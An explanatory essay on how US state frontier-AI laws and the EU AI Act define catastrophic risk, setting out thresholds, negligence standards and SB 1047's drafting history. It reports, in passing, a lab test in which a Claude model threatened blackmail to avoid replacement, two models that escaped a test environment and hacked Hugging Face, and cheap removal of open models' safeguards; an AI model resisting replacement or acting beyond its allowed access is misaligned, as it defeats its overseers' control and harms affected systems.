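# How frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk, and whether they require it to be reduced below a set level

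## What these laws regulate, and four things called a threshold

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators passed them because they worried that such a model could help someone kill many people, or could itself cause damage on the scale of a major disaster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has similar rules that cover a wider set of harms.

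All of these laws require developers to address catastrophic risk, but the three state laws don't limit how much risk a company may create. In California, for example, a large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the company decides how much risk may remain.

### Models, dangers and the companies' own plans

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data so that people can use it for many purposes. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models at a given time. Because the most advanced models keep changing and a statute needs a fixed test, legislators use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. In the three states, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*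 (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, traces the figure to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

Computation is a rough proxy. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release, was not on the list. Either it took less computation or nobody outside Anthropic had a good estimate, and both possibilities count against the measure. About fifteen more models fell between 10^25 and 10^26, above the EU's cutoff but below the American one.

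These laws single out biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although AI models also cause other harm, such as deepfakes and fraud. In its analysis of the bill that became California's law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained this focus in terms of marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with older tools such as a search engine. A search engine can point someone to papers on dangerous pathogens, but the committee was concerned that a frontier model can also pull the papers together and guide a person through the work, which used to take an expert. It made the same argument about writing malicious code, and added that models able to act with little human prompting might commit crimes or evade control in ways earlier software could not.

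The committee's evidence was uneven. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and got explanations of how a person without training might obtain them. The exercise showed that the information was accessible, but nobody tried to make a pathogen. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-design system to seek out toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents in six hours. None of these laws would cover that system, which was small and specialised. On loss of control, the committee cited laboratory tests, including one in which a Claude model threatened blackmail after being told that engineers would soon replace it. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how to interpret such tests.

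The evidence on cyber risk has since become much stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes models that found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

Companies wrote their own rules for these dangers before any legislature did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the history. METR introduced the idea of safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such policies. Four more made the same promise later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy.

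Under most of the policies, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and must add safeguards before going further if the model reaches a level the policy describes. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

The state laws adopted this device, calling it a "frontier AI framework", and made it compulsory for the largest companies. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the finding almost word for word.

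So the laws adopted an existing kind of document, one that the company writes and can revise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who write about these laws use "threshold" for four different things, so readers can easily think a law limits risk when it does not.

A coverage threshold determines which models and companies the law applies to. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For example, under California's law, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework.

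A harm threshold determines how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. The states set this threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack carried out by an unsupervised AI system that destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody would not meet it.

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and they appear mainly in the companies' own plans. OpenAI's plan, as METR quotes it, has a "High" level for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The plan calls for stronger safeguards before such a model is released.

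An acceptable-risk level is the maximum permitted chance of a serious harm. For example, a rule could prohibit releasing a model if the chance of its contributing to a catastrophe exceeds one in 100,000 a year. The three state AI laws set no such level, though some laws on other hazardous activities do.

A law can have the other three thresholds and still put no limit on risk. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, so the law covers the company in full. Tests show that the model gives novices real help towards producing a known pathogen, which crosses a capability threshold in the company's framework. The framework calls for filters on biology questions and tighter security, and the company installs both. Its staff then estimate a remaining one-in-200 chance each year that someone will get past the filters and carry out an attack that kills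 more than 50 people. The company publishes a summary of this assessment, as the law requires, and releases the model.

The numbers are invented, but a real company in this position would comply with California's statute unless its own framework promised a lower figure. Other law, such as negligence, would still apply. For one model from one company, a yearly chance of one in 200 comes to about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.049).

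### Risk, harm, and when a rule applies

The example depends on the distinction between a harm, which is an outcome such as an attack that kills 60 people, and a risk, which is the chance of that outcome, here one in 200 a year. Because luck affects whether harm occurs, a careful company may cause harm in its first month while a reckless one causes none for a decade.

The statutes' wording makes the distinction harder to see. California's vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 and the first version of New York's law used "critical harm" for the outcome itself. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define "catastrophic risk" and put the figure of 50 casualties inside that definition. The figure measures the size of the disaster, and the definition sets no number for its likelihood, but placing the figure in a definition of risk can make it look like a cap on risk.

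The timing of a rule also matters. Ordinary liability law applies after someone has been injured and sues, when a court decides whether the company must pay. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful, but that reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic.

Legislators can also write rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. The strictest rules require approval in advance, so a company may not release its product until a regulator agrees. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contrasts California's approach with both approval in advance and reliance on liability alone. SB 53, the California law now in force, does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. But the state can seek a penalty against a large developer that fails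 to publish its framework or violates it, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

A rule that applies in advance and also limits the risk itself raises a problem of proof. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to count. The California committee called the wider difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a response that lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence, and has government check their claims. This is a serious argument for starting with disclosure, but it leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much while the evidence accumulates.

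### The ladder of duties

The duties that a law can place on a developer form a ladder, from the least demanding to the most.

1. *Assess and disclose.* The developer must study the risk and report what it finds. A violation consists of failing to publish or report, or of making a false or misleading statement.
2. *Follow one's own published plan.* A violation consists of a gap between what the developer's framework promised and what the developer did.
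3. *Keep risk below "unreasonable".* A violation consists of creating more risk than a court finds reasonable, even if the developer disclosed everything and kept every promise.
4. *Keep risk below a stated level.* A violation consists of exceeding the figure in the rule, however reasonable the developer's conduct may have been.

The work of enforcement changes a good deal along the way. To show that a company failed to publish a report, an attorney general needs little more than the company's website and a calendar. To show that it broke its own plan, the attorney general needs to know what happened inside the company, and needs a plan specific enough to break. (A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to catch anyone violating.)

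Under the unreasonable-risk standard, a vague plan no longer protects the company, but the court has to judge how likely and how bad the harm was, and what precautions would have cost, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. With a stated risk level, the court would not have to decide what counts as reasonable. The two sides would instead argue about how to measure the risk, and the stated level would be only as useful as the method for checking a model against it.

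SB 53 requires developers to make disclosures and follow their own plans. A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic design. The Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit should make broken promises easier to find, but it does not raise the standard, because the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework and disclosure duties, none of which caps the risk.

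SB 1047 would have gone further by banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, and New York's legislature passed a similar ban but later dropped it. The EU's act is harder to classify because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which seems to go beyond disclosure, while the accompanying Code of Practice has each company define its own risk tiers. No law in this group sets a numerical level of acceptable risk.

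### The laws and their dates

As of 5 December 2026, only the EU's act and California's SB 53 are in force.

- **California SB 1047.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so it never became law.
- **EU AI Act.** In force since 1 August 2024. The EU has since begun to enforce its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.
- **California SB 53.** Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
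- **New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.** Not yet in force. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with changes that brought it closer to California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) recounts. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported her signature on the amending bill in March 2026. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* carries an effective date of 1 January 2027.
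- **Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).** Not yet in force. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as reported by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later, on 1 January 2028.
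- **Bills in the US Congress.** None has become law.

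## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill that would have barred unreasonable risk

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and the California legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and no state has such a ban today.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The dollar thresholds would have kept small companies out even if computing became much cheaper.

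### What counted as a critical harm

The bill defined "critical harm" as any of four kinds of harm that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or "materially enabled":

1. *Weapons.* Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. *Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.* A model conducts an attack or series of attacks, or gives precise instructions for one, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
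3. *Crimes by a model.* A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The crime has to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. *Other grave harms* to public safety and security, of comparable severity.

The weapons item does not include the $500 million figure. If terrorists released anthrax and made a city centre unusable for a year, but nobody fell ill, the state would have had to rely on the fourth item.

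The bill does not define "mass casualties". "Casualties" usually includes the injured as well as the dead, but a court would have had to decide whether ten deaths or fifty injuries were enough. SB 53 specifies a number. SB 1047 also leaves "precise instructions" and "limited human oversight" undefined.

The fourth item was the loosest. In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) called it a vague catch-all and asked for its removal, but the legislature kept it. A catch-all is useful when nobody can list every possible disaster, but a developer can hardly test a model for an unnamed harm.

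The bill also excluded some harms, chiefly those that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Legislators struggled with this exclusion. An earlier draft counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), pointed out that this test might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife.

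Amendments in August added the reference to an ordinary person. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the change with an example in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a model helped someone release a bioweapon by pulling together obscure virology papers, the harm would count even though a specialist could have found every paper.

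### The duties and the ban on release

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol". The protocol resembled the frontier AI framework in today's state laws, except that the developer could not decide for itself how much protection was enough. Its protections, if they worked, had to satisfy a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

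Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

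The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. They could have used such a model internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance, and not, for example, to write the company's software.

Most of the bill's duties concerned the developer's conduct, but the ban concerned the risk that the model posed. A company that took every sensible precaution and still found a high remaining chance of disaster would have had to hold the model back. In the previous section's example, an invented company's model carried a one-in-200 yearly chance of a deadly attack. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that this risk was unreasonable even if the company had made its disclosures and kept its promises.

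The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe when the developer would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer would decide when to shut a model down, and the state would need a court order to force it to.

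### What the earlier drafts demanded

Early drafts of the bill called for more confidence that a model was safe. They included a "limited duty exemption", which spared a developer most of the bill's requirements if it certified, under penalty of perjury, that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety. Developers could determine this before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22, because developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

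The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The same amendments strengthened the ban on release. The draft had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the committee's staff worried that a court might read this as requiring them only to try not to release it. But the amendments also deleted a similar instruction not to begin training such a model.

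The bill at first required developers outside the exemption to write a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" either that they would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that their safeguards would prevent critical harms from it. After the June amendments, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both versions stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but opponents claimed that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this among the false claims about the bill and suggests that it contributed to the standard's removal.

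In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The change shifted the test from how sure one can be of the result to how the developer behaved. Brookings expected less rigour in safety and more legal certainty, which seems right for the protocol, but the ban on release still depended on the risk itself.

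The perjury provision was dropped at the same time. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so the start-up investor Y Combinator was wrong to promote the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions would not qualify. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more convincingly that officers would be swearing to estimates that are imprecise by nature, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, so the bill probably lost little by dropping the provision.

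### How reasonable care works

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, the part of tort law that deals with careless injury. Someone who injures another person by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation must pay for the injury. A court considers how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how much it would have cost to prevent.

Judge Learned Hand put these three considerations into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

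B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. (If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the amount of the reduction.)

Suppose a filter on a model's answers costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.2%. The filter prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $1 billion, or $8 million a year, so a reasonable developer would install it. If it cut the chance only to 0.7%, it would prevent an expected loss of $3 million a year, and leaving it out would not be negligent under this test. Juries rarely do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors.

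It also shows why the law doesn't need a fixed number. The acceptable chance of harm depends on how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to lower that chance. A one-in-10,000 chance may be reasonable if the harm is a dented fence but not if it is a pandemic. But a company can't look up the acceptable chance in advance.

Industry custom counts as evidence, but it doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

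Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so following its protocol would have helped a developer without guaranteeing that it won. If every developer had a weak protocol, a court could still have found that all of them fell short.

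### The objections

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was too vague. The firm wrote that courts might eventually clarify it, but that uncertainty would discourage developers in the short term, which it considered the most critical time for AI development. Its letter predates the August amendments and criticized the phrase "reasonable assurance", which has little legal history. Brookings pointed out that reasonable care, by contrast, has hundreds of years of precedent.

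Precedent gives a court a method for judging whether a risk is unreasonable, but the court needs a probability to apply it, and nobody has a good one for an AI-assisted pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would cause $1 trillion in losses and a precaution costs $10 million. If one expert thinks the precaution lowers the chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million and the developer must take it, but if another puts the reduction at one in a million, it is worth $1 million and the developer may skip it. Both experts could be honest. An unreasonable-risk standard leaves this uncertainty in place, but it lets a court make the decision rather than the company that profits from the release.

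A second objection was that the bill would hold developers liable for other people's crimes. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable instead, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter, arguing that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to stop it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Calvin added that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker.

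The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill's requirements were new. Its defenders said that negligence law already required reasonable care from AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is limited, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss. That argument is fair for a customer whose business loses money, but much weaker for victims of a biological attack, who are physically injured and never signed a contract with the developer.

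The hardest objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics said the shutdown requirement would end open releases, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. This part of the dispute was about drafting, because the wording before August could be read that way. The final text limited the requirement to models the developer controls.

The ban on release was a bigger problem for open models, and redrafting could not easily fix it. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The original developer would have remained responsible for the modified model unless the person modifying it had done very extensive fine-tuning, in which case responsibility would have passed to that person. The Assembly committee's staff doubted whether developers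 could guarantee safety on these terms, noting that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), whereas GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion.

The sponsors replied that they had protected the open-source community, chiefly by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. That exemption protected people who build on open models, but not a company deciding whether to publish a dangerous one, and a jury might well have found that publishing it was unreasonable. Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model would help novices make a pathogen, and anyone could remove its safeguards for a few dollars, the ban would have been working as intended.

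### Enforcement

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. The Attorney General could also have sought court orders and damages, including punitive damages.

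The August amendments allowed these penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind in its July letter, arguing that the state should punish companies for causing catastrophes instead of judging their precautions in advance, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

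The amendment barred the Attorney General only from seeking civil penalties before a critical harm was imminent or had occurred, though Brookings took it to bar any suit before then. Anthropic (2024), writing to the governor in August, recognised that the Attorney General could still seek a court order enforcing any part of the bill before any harm, and worried that the state might overuse this power. Calvin answered that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A release that risked mass casualties would seem likely to qualify, though the state would have needed to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

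Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The veto and the working group

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

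None of these reasons was about how much risk a developer should be allowed to create. The message does not use the phrases "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk". The remark about stringent standards comes closest, but Newsom objected that they applied to the wrong systems. He did not say they were too strict for a dangerous model. He also called for "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

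Newsom's complaint about basic functions is also a weak objection to the ban, which applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large model that did only low-risk tasks, such as summarising emails, could have been sold. His complaint was stronger against the protocol and audit requirements, which applied to every covered model however its developer used it.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while he could still change the text.

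Newsom then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the main recommendations. On Newsom's complaint about model size, the group advised against relying on any single measure to decide which models to regulate, and wanted governments to be able to change the measures as well as the thresholds.

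Most of the recommendations that the committee quotes are about getting information from companies. The working group wanted developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, and to report serious incidents. It warned against letting companies keep their research on risk to themselves, citing the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the recommendations into law, and left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

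## How California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk". Large developers must publish a plan for managing this risk and summarise their assessments of it, but they may leave out any danger the definition doesn't cover.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), treats a risk as catastrophic if it meets all of these conditions:

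1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
4. In that incident the model would do at least one of three things:
   - *Weapons.* It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
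   - *Autonomous attacks and crimes.* With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
   - *Loss of control.* It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who look for security flaws. Connecticut's act uses almost the same words (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes the act's frontier-model provisions as whistleblower protections. Any gap in California's wording is therefore likely to exist in the other states' laws too.

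### How likely the harm must be

In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, so a company probably can't avoid the definition by declining to test its model. "Material" means roughly that the risk is large enough to matter. SB 53 defines neither word and sets no minimum probability.

The developer makes the first judgment about whether a risk is material, because it carries out the assessments and writes the plan. Suppose two companies each estimate a one-in-2,000 yearly chance that their model will help someone carry out a deadly biological attack, but only one treats the risk as material. The Attorney General could argue in court that the other company was wrong, but the statute sets no numerical limit that the company would have exceeded.

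Securities law offers one way to interpret "material". The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. By that test, a bigger disaster could be material at a lower probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, while a one-in-100 chance of an attack that kills 60 people amounts to 0.6. The pandemic would be the more material risk, although it is a hundred times less likely. But SB 53 doesn't require courts to use this test, and a developer could just as honestly decide that a one-in-10,000 chance is too remote to matter.

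The definition also requires that the developer's conduct would "materially contribute" to the harm, though the model doesn't have to be the main cause. The listed conduct includes "storage", so the definition can cover the risk that thieves will steal a poorly protected model and use it in an attack. It also includes "development" and "use", which means the definition covers models that the company never releases.

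### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53's threshold of "more than 50 people" appears to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. The law does not define "serious injury." It also does not combine casualties with property damage, so an incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $950 million of property would meet neither threshold.

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's amendments cut this to 50 without explanation and did not change the $1 billion figure. The committee's analysis described the threshold as high enough to capture only "the most dire situations".

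The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, too few casualties to meet the law's threshold. An identical attack with AI help would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including contamination of buildings, and perhaps only if a court treated all the letters as one incident.

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should cover software, data and cryptocurrency as well as buildings and machines. It excludes losses in the value of equity (shares). If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and data, and the company's market value then fell by $4 billion, only the $200 million would count.

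Lost revenue is harder to classify. Suppose an attack shuts down a payment network for five days. Repairs cost $40 million, and merchants lose $1.5 billion in sales. The incident exceeds the threshold only if the lost sales count.

Most purely financial losses, such as lost sales, probably don't count, because a merchant doesn't own a sale that never took place. The legislature also removed the words about money from the July version, which had referred to damage to "rights in money or property". But a right to payment under an existing contract is a kind of intangible property, so some financial losses might still qualify. The legislature's decision to exclude share prices by name is fairly weak evidence that it thought other purely financial losses would count, since shares are property and future sales usually are not.

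### What counts as a single incident

Suppose criminals use a model that acts without supervision to attack 300 companies, causing $5 million of damage at each. The total is $1.5 billion, but each attack causes only 0.5% of the damage the definition requires.

Whether the attacks count together as a single incident depends on how closely they are linked. If the model released one piece of malicious code that spread to all 300 companies overnight, most people would call that a single incident. If it worked through a list of companies over eight months, breaking into each in a different way, a court would more likely find 300 incidents. Many real campaigns would fall between these cases. For example, the model might get into all 300 companies through the same software supplier but do the damage over several weeks.

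The drafting history favours a narrow reading. In July the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included the eight-month campaign. The legislature then deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", and courts often treat a deletion like this as evidence that lawmakers did not want what the words covered. (SB 1047 had expressly included a "series" of cyberattacks.)

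On the other hand, SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, and people do use "incident" for long and complicated events. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, calls all of this one incident, even though it reports that the models took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and reached accounts on several other services.

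It is also not entirely clear which event "incident" refers to. The harm must arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident could be the model's own act rather than the attack that follows. For example, a model might teach a group to make a nerve agent, which the group then releases in ten places over a year, seriously injuring eight people each time. If the incident is the model's teaching, it led to 80 injuries and the case qualifies. If each release is a separate incident, the case does not qualify, because eight injuries is far below the threshold.

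The narrow reading fits fraud poorly, because large frauds usually have many victims. The listed crimes include "theft by false pretense", roughly what most people mean by fraud. A model that cheated 600,000 people out of $2,000 each would take $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Unless a court added such thefts together, this part of the definition would apply only to enormous single thefts, such as one from a cryptocurrency exchange. This is a reason to treat closely linked acts as one incident, though the deletion remains a serious obstacle to that reading.

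### Cyberattacks directed by people

The definition covers using a model for advice on biological weapons, but apparently not for advice on cyberattacks.

Suppose a model helps a man with basic laboratory training release a pathogen. It explains each step and corrects his mistakes, while he makes all the decisions. This fits the weapons item because the model has given expert-level assistance. Now suppose the same model helps a gang shut down a regional power grid, and sixty people die in the blackout. The model finds the weak points, writes the malicious code and fixes the errors, while the gang chooses the targets and approves each step. The model's help may have been just as expert and necessary, but this attack seems to fall outside the definition because the model acted under meaningful human oversight.

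The legislature narrowed this part of the bill too. The July version listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" separately, and applied a condition of "limited human intervention" only to other crimes. The final text removes "assist" and applies a stricter version of that condition to cyberattacks. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

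Outside readers have generally understood the final text the same way. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, summarises the item as "Autonomous cyberattack". The online guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* applies the human oversight condition to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. The disclose.io survey describes security testing directed by a person as "plainly outside" the formula, and the same reasoning would apply to an attack directed by a criminal.

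The most promising argument for a wider reading concerns the word "meaningful". A criminal who gives an AI agent a list of targets in the evening and checks the results in the morning has not supervised it much. A court could reasonably find that this oversight was not meaningful, even though a person began the attack and wanted it to succeed. The gap would then cover only attacks that people actually manage, and it would shrink as models came to need less management. A gang that approved four or five important decisions during a week-long attack would be a difficult case.

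Some attacks might also fit one of the other items. An agent that went on to attack systems its user had never chosen would arguably have evaded the user's control. An attack that made a chemical plant release toxic gas might count as the release of a chemical weapon, a term SB 53 doesn't define. It is less convincing to say that a model evades its developer's control whenever a criminal tricks it into ignoring its safety training, because the criminal has got around the controls and the model is doing what its user wants.

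The Attorney General could also appeal to the law's purpose, but the narrow reading is probably correct. The legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks, and in September 2025 the committee warned that state-sponsored attackers could use AI against power grids. Both descriptions naturally include people using AI as a tool. But courts seldom let a general statement of purpose override a specific condition, particularly after the legislature has deleted the word that would have settled the question.

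Companies have not limited themselves to SB 53's definition. The framework Anthropic published to comply with the law includes "cyber offense" without confining it to attacks by unsupervised models. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, but its list of priority risks includes "offensive cyber operations" with no condition that the model act alone.

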